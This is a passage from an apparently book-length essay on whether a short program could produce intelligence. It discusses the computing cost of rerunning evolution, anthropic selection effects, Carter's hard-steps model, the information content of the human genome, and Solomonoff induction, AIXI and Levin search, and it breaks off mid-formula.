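### The cost of rerunning evolution

In their 2012 paper, Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat a billion years of animal evolution in one year. They counted only nervous systems, since engineers who can plug a computer into the wall don't need to evolve a metabolism. The calculation goes like this:

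1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 100,000, that makes 10^24 neurons.
2. Allowing ten times as many, to cover all other animals, gives 10^25.
3. Simulating one neuron for one second takes between about 1 arithmetic operation, in models that lump neurons together, and about 10^10, in models that follow the branches of each cell.
4. Fitting a billion years into one year means running a billion times faster than life.

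Multiplying these figures gives 10^34 to 10^44 operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom print 10^31 for the low end, a thousand times less than their inputs imply. Over the year, the corrected range is 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations.

Ajeya Cotra arrived at a similar figure in her 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. She compared training such a system with several biological processes. According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, one comparison, the evolution anchor, assumes that training will take as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her calculation in full. She took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm. About 10^21 nematodes, each performing 10,000 operations per second, make 10^25 operations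 per second. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds, giving a total of 10^41 operations.

Counting nematodes rather than people makes less difference than one might expect. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, so seven billion people perform about 7 × 10^24 per second, slightly less than the nematodes, and there were no people for most of evolutionary history.

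Finzi and colleagues put the training of Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, at about 10^25 operations. Cotra's figure of 10^41 is 10^16 times as large. Newer models have used more computation than Llama 3 70B, but their developers mostly keep the amounts private. A million chips running continuously for a year, each at 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10^28 operations, probably more than any training run so far. At that rate, 10^41 operations would take about three trillion years, over 200 times the age of the universe.

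Faster hardware would not close the gap soon. Shulman and Bostrom started from the Japanese K computer, then the fastest in the world at 10^16 operations per second. They noted that ordinary computers had recently been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would bring the K computer's successors to about 10^31 operations per second, still a thousand times too slow for the low end of the corrected range.

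An engineer could search for intelligence less wastefully than evolution did, though. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence and often acted against it, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of the selection was instead for success in contests between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always killed their carriers also keep recurring. An engineer could avoid all this and use a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom think such improvements could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they say they have no good basis for choosing between 5, 10 and 25.

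### A world to evolve in

Both estimates cover the brains but not the world around them. Evolution on Earth took place in a physical environment that already existed, while a programmer has to compute a realistic one. Sempere objects to Cotra's estimate for this reason. A neuron's behaviour depends on what the animal sees and touches, so a simulation that leaves out the surroundings cannot determine it.

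Simulating the environment could take a negligible or an enormous amount of computation, depending on whether the animals can share one world. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 operations per second. If all the animals shared one such world, it would add practically nothing to the 10^25 operations per second needed to simulate their brains. But if each of Cotra's 10^21 worms needed a separate world of that quality, the worlds would take 5 × 10^32 operations per second, fifty million times as much as the brains.

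Shulman and Bostrom expect that an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would evolve intelligence better, and with less computation, than a close copy of nature. They may well be right, but the plateaus in artificial life suggest that such an environment is hard to design. Somebody also has to write each shortcut into the program. The short program in the existence claim contains only the laws of physics and the early state, so it has no shortcuts and must simulate the atoms. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms. Updating each one every femtosecond (10^-15 seconds, a common step in simulations of molecules) for four billion years would take about 10^82 updates, without counting the rest of the universe or the extra computation needed for quantum mechanics.

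These totals therefore estimate the computation needed to repeat evolution, but they are a poor guide to how much is needed to build intelligence in some other way. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, finds that even her overall forecast for human-level AI, which centred on the 2050s, now looks too late. Today's systems do a great deal with a tiny fraction of 10^41 operations, but they learn from text that people wrote, and their training computation does not include the computation needed to evolve those people.

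### Chalmers's argument and the bias in the evidence

The philosopher David Chalmers used evolution to argue that human-level artificial intelligence is probably achievable before long. As Shulman and Bostrom quote it, his argument has two premises: that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier made a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people built aircraft.

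This goes well beyond the existence claim. Engineers might succeed by running evolution on computers, which would require the computation described above, or by finding another method. In either case, the second premise is plausible only if intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. It also assumes that what is fairly easy for evolution is not too hard for engineers, and that assumption needs evidence from outside biology.

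Shulman and Bostrom argue that the evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that intelligence is easy to evolve, because people would observe a success however rare success is. Most planets with life might produce something like people, through a smooth series of improvements from the first nervous systems to human brains, or only one in 10^1000 might. In either case, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that evolution succeeded. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only places with observers get observed.

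The existence claim holds even under the second possibility, since a pseudo-random seed that produces such a lucky history would take only about 3,300 bits. But testing each candidate seed would mean running evolution on another planet.

A small example shows how the selection effect changes the evidence. Suppose the universe contains a billion planets with life, and we have two hypotheses about how often intelligence evolves on them. Under "Common", it evolves on one planet in ten, and under "Rare", on one in a million. Before considering our own existence, we think the two hypotheses are equally likely.

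We can't treat the Earth as a planet picked at random, because on a planet without intelligent life, nobody would be there to ask how common intelligence is. If we could, intelligence evolving here would be 100,000 times as probable under Common as under Rare, and we should then be almost certain of Common.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss two ways of correcting for this. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers. Common predicts about 100 million civilisations and Rare about 1,000, but under both hypotheses every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Finding ourselves on such a planet therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis, and the odds stay even.

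Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. If the civilisations are of similar size, Common has 100,000 times as many observers, so it becomes 100,000 times as likely as Rare. The naive reasoning gave the same answer.

Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption can thus be confident that intelligence is not extraordinarily hard to evolve. But the assumption has consequences that many people find hard to believe. Even if the other evidence favoured the one-in-10^1000 hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone using the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis is false. They must also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us if they give that any chance at all. Shulman and Bostrom do not choose between the two approaches.

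The size of the universe matters even without the self-indication assumption. If only 1,000 planets had life, Rare would give a 99.9% chance that no observers existed anywhere, so the existence of any observers would favour Common by about a thousand to one. The selection effect can therefore hide the difficulty of evolving intelligence only if there are enough planets for intelligence to evolve somewhere. Physicists do not know how far the universe extends beyond the part we can observe, so it may well be large enough.

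### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under the self-sampling assumption, we can still learn from anything in our past that observers could have evolved without. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation, since people could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins. If one hypothesis predicts echolocation on every inhabited planet and another predicts it on 1% of them, finding it here multiplies the odds of the first against the second by a hundred.

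The intelligence of other animals is evidence of the same kind. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number. Our existence as observers guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line, so these cases are good evidence that evolving a crow's brain from a simple nervous system does not require extraordinary luck.

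They are weaker evidence about the rest of the path, because octopuses, crows and people all inherited nerve cells from their common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom think nervous systems evolved only once. The lucky accident could have happened before that ancestor, or it could be some obscure feature of the ancestor. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use opsins, a family of proteins that their common ancestor already had.

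A crow's brain might also work in a way that natural selection cannot easily extend to human abilities, just as chess programs beat every human at chess but cannot hold a conversation. In slides, Shulman lists three possibilities that fit the animal evidence: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the final step from an animal like a crow or a chimpanzee may be hard, or the common ancestor may have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

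The first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from following. Humans have taken the role of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions, and every other human species is gone. Most civilisations would probably be alone on their planet even if human-level intelligence were fairly easy to evolve, so the lack of a second such species on Earth is little evidence that the final step was hard.

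### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of evolution that intelligence is rare, because it usually takes far longer to evolve than stars last. People appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of ten billion years. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution with the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the average time that intelligence takes to evolve were close to the Sun's lifetime. If the average were far shorter, people should have appeared much earlier. If it were far longer, most planets would never produce intelligent life, and the few that did would have to do so before their stars died. Observers on those planets would then find themselves fairly late in their star's life, as we do.

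He attributed the difficulty to one or two hard steps, meaning necessary changes that would take longer on average than the whole time available. The model makes a prediction about timing. If a hard step has a small, constant chance of occurring each year, the chance that it has occurred by time $t$ is proportional to $t$. For $n$ hard steps that have to occur in order, the chance is proportional to $t^n$. Among planets where all the steps were completed by the deadline $T$, the share that had finished by time $t$ is therefore

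$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

Later models suggest that the Earth will stay habitable for less time than Carter had assumed, with perhaps a billion years left before the warming Sun makes it uninhabitable. If people appeared after 4.5 of a possible 5.6 billion years, then with one hard step, 80% of the planets that produce intelligent life would have done so as early as ours. With seven steps the share is about 21%, which is unremarkable. With a hundred it is about three in ten billion. So the model fits our timing with several hard steps, but not with hundreds.

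The timing of the steps in Earth's history is weak evidence of how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. One lock takes ten hours on average and another takes a hundred. Among the successes, both will have taken similar times, typically 15 or 20 minutes, because anyone who took much longer ran out of time. The same would be true of a lock that took a million years on average. One step in Earth's history could therefore be so improbable that it almost never happens anywhere, and we could not tell from how long it took.

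Still, the model limits when luck could have helped. Hard steps should usually be hundreds of millions of years apart, so two of them are very unlikely to fall within the roughly six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck cannot have sped up evolution evenly, so ordinary natural selection must have been enough between a few hard steps.

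Biologists and geologists had mostly left this debate to physicists and economists. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tests the model against the history of the Earth. It takes the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are about 840 million years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that the model predicts such even spacing.

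Carter had written that he could think of no particular reason why people should have arrived so late if intelligence were easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues suggest another explanation for the delay, which is that the Earth's environment could not have supported people earlier. Animals that need a lot of oxygen, for example, could not have evolved before photosynthesis had added enough of it to the air, regardless of luck. Changes in the environment opened one "window of habitability" after another, and each new form of life may have evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

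Supporters of hard steps also point out that each candidate seems to have happened only once, while eyes may have evolved about 40 times. But a change can look unique if several lineages made it and all but one died out. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who raised this possibility in 1986, thought it unlikely for traits that depend on many genes, because such traits should leave traces in descendants. Mills and colleagues argue that something other than improbability could explain why each of the five candidates looks unique. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

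The alternative also leaves part of Carter's coincidence unexplained. The Earth's environment took several billion years to become suitable for people, which happens to be most of the time available. On a similar planet where the same changes took twice as long, nobody would have evolved before time ran out. There could therefore still be a selection effect, but for geological rather than biological luck. The two explanations can also be combined. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, defends a model with roughly three to nine hard steps, but allows for fewer if some of the time was spent waiting for the right conditions.

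The atmospheres of other planets could help settle the question, according to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration. If there are no hard steps, Earth-like planets of different ages should show the full range of atmospheres that Earth has had. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step, almost none of them should have air like ours. The step from animals to people would be much harder to check this way, because a planet with crows and a planet with early humans would have much the same air.

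## What the size of the genome shows

A fertilised human egg becomes a baby with a working brain in nine months, and an adult who can do algebra in less than twenty years. Most of the instructions that make it a person rather than a mouse are in its genome, the complete DNA sequence that nearly every cell carries. The genome is therefore a second candidate for a short program that generates intelligence. It is much longer than the laws of physics, but it produces an intelligent adult within twenty years, while evolution took about four billion years to produce one. In terms of Bennett's logical depth, the genome already contains the result of a long computation.

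### Counting the letters

The human genome is about 3 billion letters long. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole sequence takes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

The genome could be compressed, because much of its sequence is repetitive. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, found that repeats make up 53% to 58% of ape DNA outside the sex chromosomes. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, gives the example of Alu, a stretch of about 300 letters. More than a million copies of it make up about 11% of human DNA. A compressor could store the stretch once, then list where the copies go and how they differ.

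The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed that lossless compression would reduce the genome to about 50 million bytes. That seems optimistic, because each copy of a repeated sequence has picked up its own random mutations, and random changes do not compress. But a program for building a brain could probably leave out most of these mutations.

Much of the sequence also has no known function. Smith estimates that only about 2% of it codes for proteins or regulates genes, which comes to about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes. One of his reasons is that closely related species can have very different amounts of DNA. The pufferfish has less than a quarter as much as the zebrafish. The 2% figure is uncertain, because some of the other DNA may have functions that haven't been discovered, but the length of a genome is clearly a poor guide to how much information an animal needs. Zador (2019), in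 *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, mentions a lungfish whose genome is over 40 times as long as ours.

### Too short for a wiring list

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares the genome with the brain's wiring. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with more than a thousand connections, or about 10^14 connections in total. Identifying one of 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits, so listing where every connection goes would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if all of it described only the brain.

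Unlike the human genome, the genome of the worm *C. elegans* could contain a complete list of the connections between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with a yes or no for every pair needs only about 91,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million. The wiring is also largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain.

The human genome could instead contain two kinds of rules. Rules of growth produce a pattern without listing it, as a short program produces the digits of pi. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Rules of learning specify how connections should change with experience, so the details depend on what the animal sees and does. Smith estimates that a person's eyes take in about 4 × 10^15 bits over 70 years, roughly the size of Zador's wiring list, though much of that input is redundant.

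Animals use both kinds of rule together. Rats have neurons called place cells, each of which becomes active when the rat is in a particular spot. Zador points out that these cells form a map the first time a young rat explores an open space, so the tendency to make maps is innate. But the contents of the map are learned, and they change whenever the rat enters a new place.

A complete description of an adult's brain would be much longer than the genome, because it would include everything the person had learned. The existence claim requires only a brain that can acquire memories, not the memories of any particular person.

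### The difference between people and chimpanzees

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen reached a smaller figure by counting only the genetic differences between people and chimpanzees. The two genomes differ at roughly 125 million letters, about 4% of the total. At two bits per letter, that is 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain, so he assumed half, or 125 million bits. Describing the brain's 100 trillion connections with ten numbers each would take about 70 quadrillion bits, over half a billion times more than that.

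At about one bit per letter of English, 125 million bits is equal to 25 million words, or 30 King James Bibles. Nielsen thought this might be too much for one person to understand, but not for a group of specialists.

The count of 125 million letters is out of date. *A high-quality bonobo genome refines the analysis of hominid evolution* explains that the original chimpanzee genome was too fragmentary for researchers to compare large parts of it with other apes' genomes. The six ape genomes that Yoo and colleagues published in 2025 are nearly complete. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in the species they compared it with. That range covers all the apes, including some much less closely related to us than chimpanzees. If the figure for people and chimpanzees were 12.5%, the bottom of the range, Nielsen's method would give 375 million bits for the brain,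 three times his original result.

The description length of the difference has probably grown by less than that. Nielsen's method counts two million bits for a duplicated stretch of a million letters, but an instruction to copy the stretch to its new position would take under a hundred. The method undercounts isolated changes, because it leaves out their positions. If 1% of the letters differ at random places, each change takes about ten bits rather than two. But the overcounting probably matters more, because gaps in the new genomes affect five to fifteen times as much sequence as single-letter changes do, and the gaps include a lot of repetitive DNA.

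Some of the differences are variation within a species, since two people's genomes also differ. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* compares eight human sequences with twelve from other apes to separate this variation from differences between species.

A more basic problem is that a list of differences isn't a complete program. Nielsen's 125 million bits describe how to change a chimpanzee's genome into a human one, so they are only enough for someone who already has the chimpanzee's genome. Nielsen grants that the key to intelligence may lie in what the two species share, although he guesses that the most interesting principles are in the part that differs. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If he is right, most of the principles are in the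 shared DNA, and the safe upper limit on the program's length is the size of the whole genome.

### The rewired ferrets

If the genome contains general rules for learning, a part of the brain that usually handles sound might learn to handle sight. In April 2000, a team led by Mriganka Sur reported in *Nature* that they had tested this on newborn ferrets. As Nielsen describes it, they rerouted the signals from the ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex.

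In a normal visual cortex, small slabs of neurons each respond to a particular orientation in what the animal sees, and the slabs form an orderly map. The auditory cortex of the rewired ferrets developed similar slabs and a similar, though messier, map. After training, the ferrets could also respond differently to lights flashing from different directions, which suggests that they had learned to see at least crudely with the auditory cortex.

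Nielsen warns against reading too much into this. The tests measured only very coarse vision, and ferrets can't report what they see. Both areas of cortex process signals from the senses, so the result is little help in judging whether the same rules could produce planning or language. The map itself may also be easy to produce. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) cites work from 1973 showing that slabs of this kind can organise themselves under simple rules that depend on use. The ferrets are good evidence that the genome doesn't need separate instructions for every detail of the visual cortex, but they do little to show that one rule accounts for the whole brain.

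### Abilities that nobody has to learn

Many animals can do complicated things too soon after birth to have learned them. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning.

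This makes the shortage of space worse, because the genome has to hold specific skills as well as general rules. Zador calls the limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests that it may be useful, because rules that have to fit into a small space are more likely to be general and also work in situations the animal's ancestors never met. He notes that people are unusual in spending perhaps more time learning than any other animal.

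Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested the bottleneck on artificial neural networks, programs that consist of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. They used a large network to do a task and a much smaller one to act as its genome. Given the labels of any two units in the large network, the small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. The procedure was as follows:

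1. Train the large network on the task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large one's connection strengths.
3. Replace the large network's connections with the ones that the small network generates.
4. Repeat, typically 500 times.

They then let the small network generate a large one and tested it before it had any training of its own. On two standard sets of images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects such as cats and aeroplanes, a network with random connections gets about 10% right. The generated networks did far better:

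| Task | Connections and other settings in the large network | Compression | Correct without training | Correct when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Objects | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Objects | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Fewer than 2,000 numbers were enough to produce a network that reads digits almost as well as a fully trained one. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, performance fell to chance, so the small network that generated them had learned more than their typical range of strengths. For two Atari video games, networks still played well after roughly 3,000-fold compression. For a simulated cheetah learning to run, the main result used only 4.9-fold compression, though the uncompressed network was already small.

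The evidence that compression favours general rules is mixed. Networks generated for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than networks that started from random connections. But networks generated for objects learned to read house numbers as fast as networks that started with a full copy of the trained connections, although the compressed version was 92 times smaller. Cheetahs trained without compression often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, while the compressed ones ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half.

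A generated network had a head start on its original task, but from any given score it improved at the same rate as a network trained from scratch.

The experiment differs from biological evolution in two large ways. What the large network learned in each round went straight into its "genome", as if children inherited what their parents had learned, which Shuvaev and colleagues call biologically unrealistic. They also used gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every connection, while natural selection relies on mutation and differences in survival. The experiment therefore shows that short descriptions of some capable networks exist, but not that evolution could find them.

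The compression is also far below the five to six orders of magnitude that the team estimates the human genome needs for the cortex. The team has reason to expect larger networks to compress better, because each unit needs its own label, but doubling the number of units adds only one bit to each label. The smallest possible "genome" therefore grows very slowly with the size of the network. It is unknown whether a "genome" that small could still produce a capable brain.

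### Kurzweil and Myers

In 2010 Kurzweil argued from the size of the genome that people could soon reverse-engineer the brain. He assigned half of his 50-million-byte figure for the genome to the brain and equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes him as saying that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears" because its design is in the genome.

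The biologist PZ Myers called that premise utterly false. In *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, a post that Gizmodo reprinted, he wrote that the genome contains "a collection of molecular tools wrapped up in bits of conditional logic". The brain takes shape as cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of these interactions. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and that he was answering people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) responded that the genome is only a seed, and that the interactions that follow add more and more information.

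They were partly arguing about different things. If "information" means description length, interactions inside the embryo add almost none, for the same reason that running a closed universe adds almost none. The earlier bound on closed systems can be extended to a baby by including everything that enters from outside:

$$K(\text{baby}) \le K(\text{genome}) + K(\text{egg}) + K(\text{surroundings}) + K(\text{chance}) + K(\text{physics}) + O(1)$$

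Here "egg" means everything in the egg apart from its DNA, "surroundings" means whatever reaches the embryo from outside, and "chance" means the outcomes of random events during development. Kurzweil counted only the first term. Whether his argument holds depends on how much of the other terms a brain needs to be intelligent.

A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, just as the source code of a compiler written in its own language is useless without a working copy of the compiler. A full description of what it takes to build a person must therefore include the egg, but this may add little. People have somewhat over 20,000 genes for proteins. If only the amount of each protein in the egg mattered, specifying it to one part in a thousand would take ten bits per protein, or about 200,000 bits in total. The arrangement of the proteins matters too, but it would have to be extremely intricate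 to need anything like the genome's 6 billion bits. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, add that the mother's genome directed the making of the egg's proteins, so much of this information is already in DNA.

Chance strongly affects a baby's exact brain wiring, and even genetically identical animals raised in the same conditions turn out differently. But identical twins can both learn algebra despite such differences. A program could use a pseudo-random generator for the chance events, as in the simulated universes discussed earlier.

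The information supplied by the surroundings is harder to dismiss. The womb provides food and chemical signals, though genes also direct how it is built. After birth, a child needs company and a language, and most of what an educated adult can do depends on other people's discoveries. The genome contains none of this. Still, people invented languages and mathematics without anyone to teach them, so a program that generated a population of human brains in a suitable world might not need to include a culture. Without one, the population would take many generations to develop algebra, rather than learning it within twenty years.

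Myers's objection is strongest against the million lines of code. Physics makes an embryo's proteins fold, its membranes stretch and its cells stick together, and Mitchell and Cheney stress that the genome doesn't have to encode any of this. A programmer would have to include that physics in the program. The laws may be short to write, but a baby contains about 3 × 10^26 atoms, and simulating their motion through nine months of growth in femtosecond steps would take something like 10^48 updates. A million modern chips would need more than 10^19 years to do this. A programmer could reduce the computation by writing rules for how whole cells behave, but those rules would lengthen the program, and biologists would first have to discover them.

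### A compressed model

Mitchell and Cheney think people misunderstand the genome because they compare it to the wrong things. No stretch of DNA corresponds to the left ear in the way that part of a blueprint corresponds to part of a building. Nor is the genome a list of explicit instructions that run one after another, as the comparison to a computer program suggests. The comparison to a recipe is closer, because a cook doesn't need to know the chemistry of baking, but it is too vague to help anyone build a model.

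Their own comparison is with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce pictures of, say, horses after passing them through a narrow middle layer. That layer is too small to store every pixel, so the network must learn what horses have in common. The network's second half, the decoder, can then turn a short list of numbers into a new horse. In this analogy, evolution does the compressing over many generations, the genome is the short list of numbers, and the growing embryo is the decoder. Unlike the network's decoder, the embryo builds itself as it decodes, because each new type of cell reads the same DNA differently.

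This doesn't conflict with the arithmetic, because a compressed model still has a length in bits. Zador's comparison is one reason to think that the genome must be compressed. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) likewise cites Mitchell and Cheney for the view that brain development follows orderly rules rather than a look-up table.

But the analogy does undermine the step in which Kurzweil and Nielsen assign half of the information to the brain. Most traits depend on a great many genetic variants, and most variants affect several traits, so asking which half of the genome is for the brain may be like asking which half of an autoencoder's numbers is for the horse's legs. The genome need not contain a separable set of instructions for intelligence.

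### How much of it is for learning

Hundreds of megabytes is not short by a programmer's standards. At Kurzweil's rate of 25 bytes per line, the uncompressed genome equals 30 million lines of code, and even the 2% with a known function equals half a million. Nielsen considered a program really short if it had at most a thousand lines. In bits, the genome is 12 million times as long as Yudkowsky's figure for the length of the laws of physics.

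A short program that generates evolution also generates genomes, so none of this counts against the existence claim. But anyone who hopes to build intelligence needs a program that is both short and reasonably fast, and the genome is our only example of a compact recipe that produces a human brain within a lifetime.

A defender of compactness can reply that most of the genome has nothing to do with learning, but is needed for things like building livers, fighting infections and making the animal afraid of snakes. Smith, in a paper he published himself, tried to estimate how little is left. He argued that the network of chemical reactions among a cell's proteins is the bottleneck for information passing from DNA to behaviour. He estimated that describing this network takes 2.4 million or 32 million bits, depending on how much the cell's editing of genetic messages matters. He then attributed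 2% of that to what makes people intelligent and other animals not. This gives about 6 or 81 kilobytes, equivalent to 240 or 3,240 lines of code at Kurzweil's rate.

Those numbers are weak evidence. They are proportional to the 2%, which is a guess about something nobody has measured. Like Nielsen's figure, they also don't count anything we share with other animals.

The structure of the brain offers better support for the reply. Much of human intelligence seems to come from the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, and Zador mentions a long-standing speculation that it consists of many copies of one basic circuit. The genome would then have to describe the circuit only once. A larger neocortex might need little more than an instruction to make more copies, which would help explain how human brains evolved from those of other apes in about six million years. The rewired ferrets are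 consistent with this speculation, since their auditory cortex could do some of the visual cortex's work.

Even so, a short learning rule might be useless without a lot of other machinery. Human babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer to look at faces when first shown them. Such preferences direct learning towards things that matter to the animal. If there are thousands of them, the part of the genome that encodes them could be much longer than the part that encodes the learning rule. Biologists can't settle this by counting the genes for each part, because the embryo uses many of the same genes to build both, along with the rest of the body.

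## What theorems say about short predictors

The genome is one recipe for an intelligent learner, but shorter recipes might exist. Mathematicians have looked for the minimum length mostly by studying prediction, which is easier to define than intelligence. A predictor takes a string of bits, such as 0101, and outputs a guess at the next bit. Almost any data, including camera images, can be written as a string of bits.

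To choose well between actions, an intelligent being needs some idea of where each would lead. Legg (2006) points out in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that any machine that learns from rewards has to predict which actions will bring them. The limits on predictors therefore also apply to these machines.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the three originators of description length, published a completely general method of prediction. It takes every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of length $|p|$ the weight $2^{-|p|}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The total weight behind a string $x$ is

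$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

We predict the next bit by comparing $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$. Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs fit. A 20-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 30-bit program prints 0101 and then ones forever. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so the next bit is 0 with probability 99.9%.

This method, Solomonoff induction, needs very little data. If a program of K bits generates the sequence, that program always fits and keeps its weight of $2^{-K}$, so the probability that the method assigns to the sequence so far can never fall below $2^{-K}$. That probability at least halves whenever the method gives the correct next bit a chance of a half or less, so this can happen at most K times. If the sequence has a 1,000-bit program, the method makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, however long the sequence continues.

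No computer can calculate M exactly. We would have to know which programs will eventually print the data, and some programs run for a very long time before they print it. Telling these apart from programs that run forever without printing anything would mean solving the halting problem. We can improve our estimate of M by running the programs for longer, but we can't know how close the estimate is.

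Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program that could be its environment and that fits everything it has done and observed. It weights these programs as Solomonoff did and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is also the best possible agent by the mathematical definition of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed, which scores an agent $\pi$ by

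$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu$$

where $\mu$ ranges over computable environments and $V^\pi_\mu$ is the reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$.

AIXI takes a few lines to state and describes optimal behaviour in an enormous range of environments, so it comes close to being a compact theory of intelligence. But it is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. Hutter also designed a computable version that does at least as well as any agent limited to time *t* and size *l*, but it takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. To match every agent of up to 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of code, it would need about 10^301 times as long as those agents.

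### Searching through every program

Some short programs that a computer can run are optimal in a weaker sense. In 1973 Leonid Levin described one, called Levin search, for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. It runs all programs at once, giving a program of length *l* a share $2^{-l}$ of the computing time, and checks their outputs. If some program of length *l* takes *t* steps to find the factors, including the time to check them, Levin search finds them in at most $2^l t$ steps.

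Levin search takes at most a constant multiple of the best program's running time, because the multiplier $2^l$, where $l$ is the program's length in bits, does not depend on the size of the number to be factored. The multiplier is about 10^15 for a 50-bit program and about 10^301 for a 1,000-bit program.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, got rid of this multiplying factor for problems where we already have a correct program, however slow. His algorithm does three things in parallel:

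1. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs. When a proof shows that some program always gives the same answers as the slow one, within a stated time limit, that program goes on a list.
2. It spends 10% working out the time limits of the listed programs for the problem at hand, and keeps track of the lowest.
3. It spends 80% running the program with the lowest limit so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until a run finishes.

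For any program $p$ that has such a proof, the time this takes on input $x$ is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

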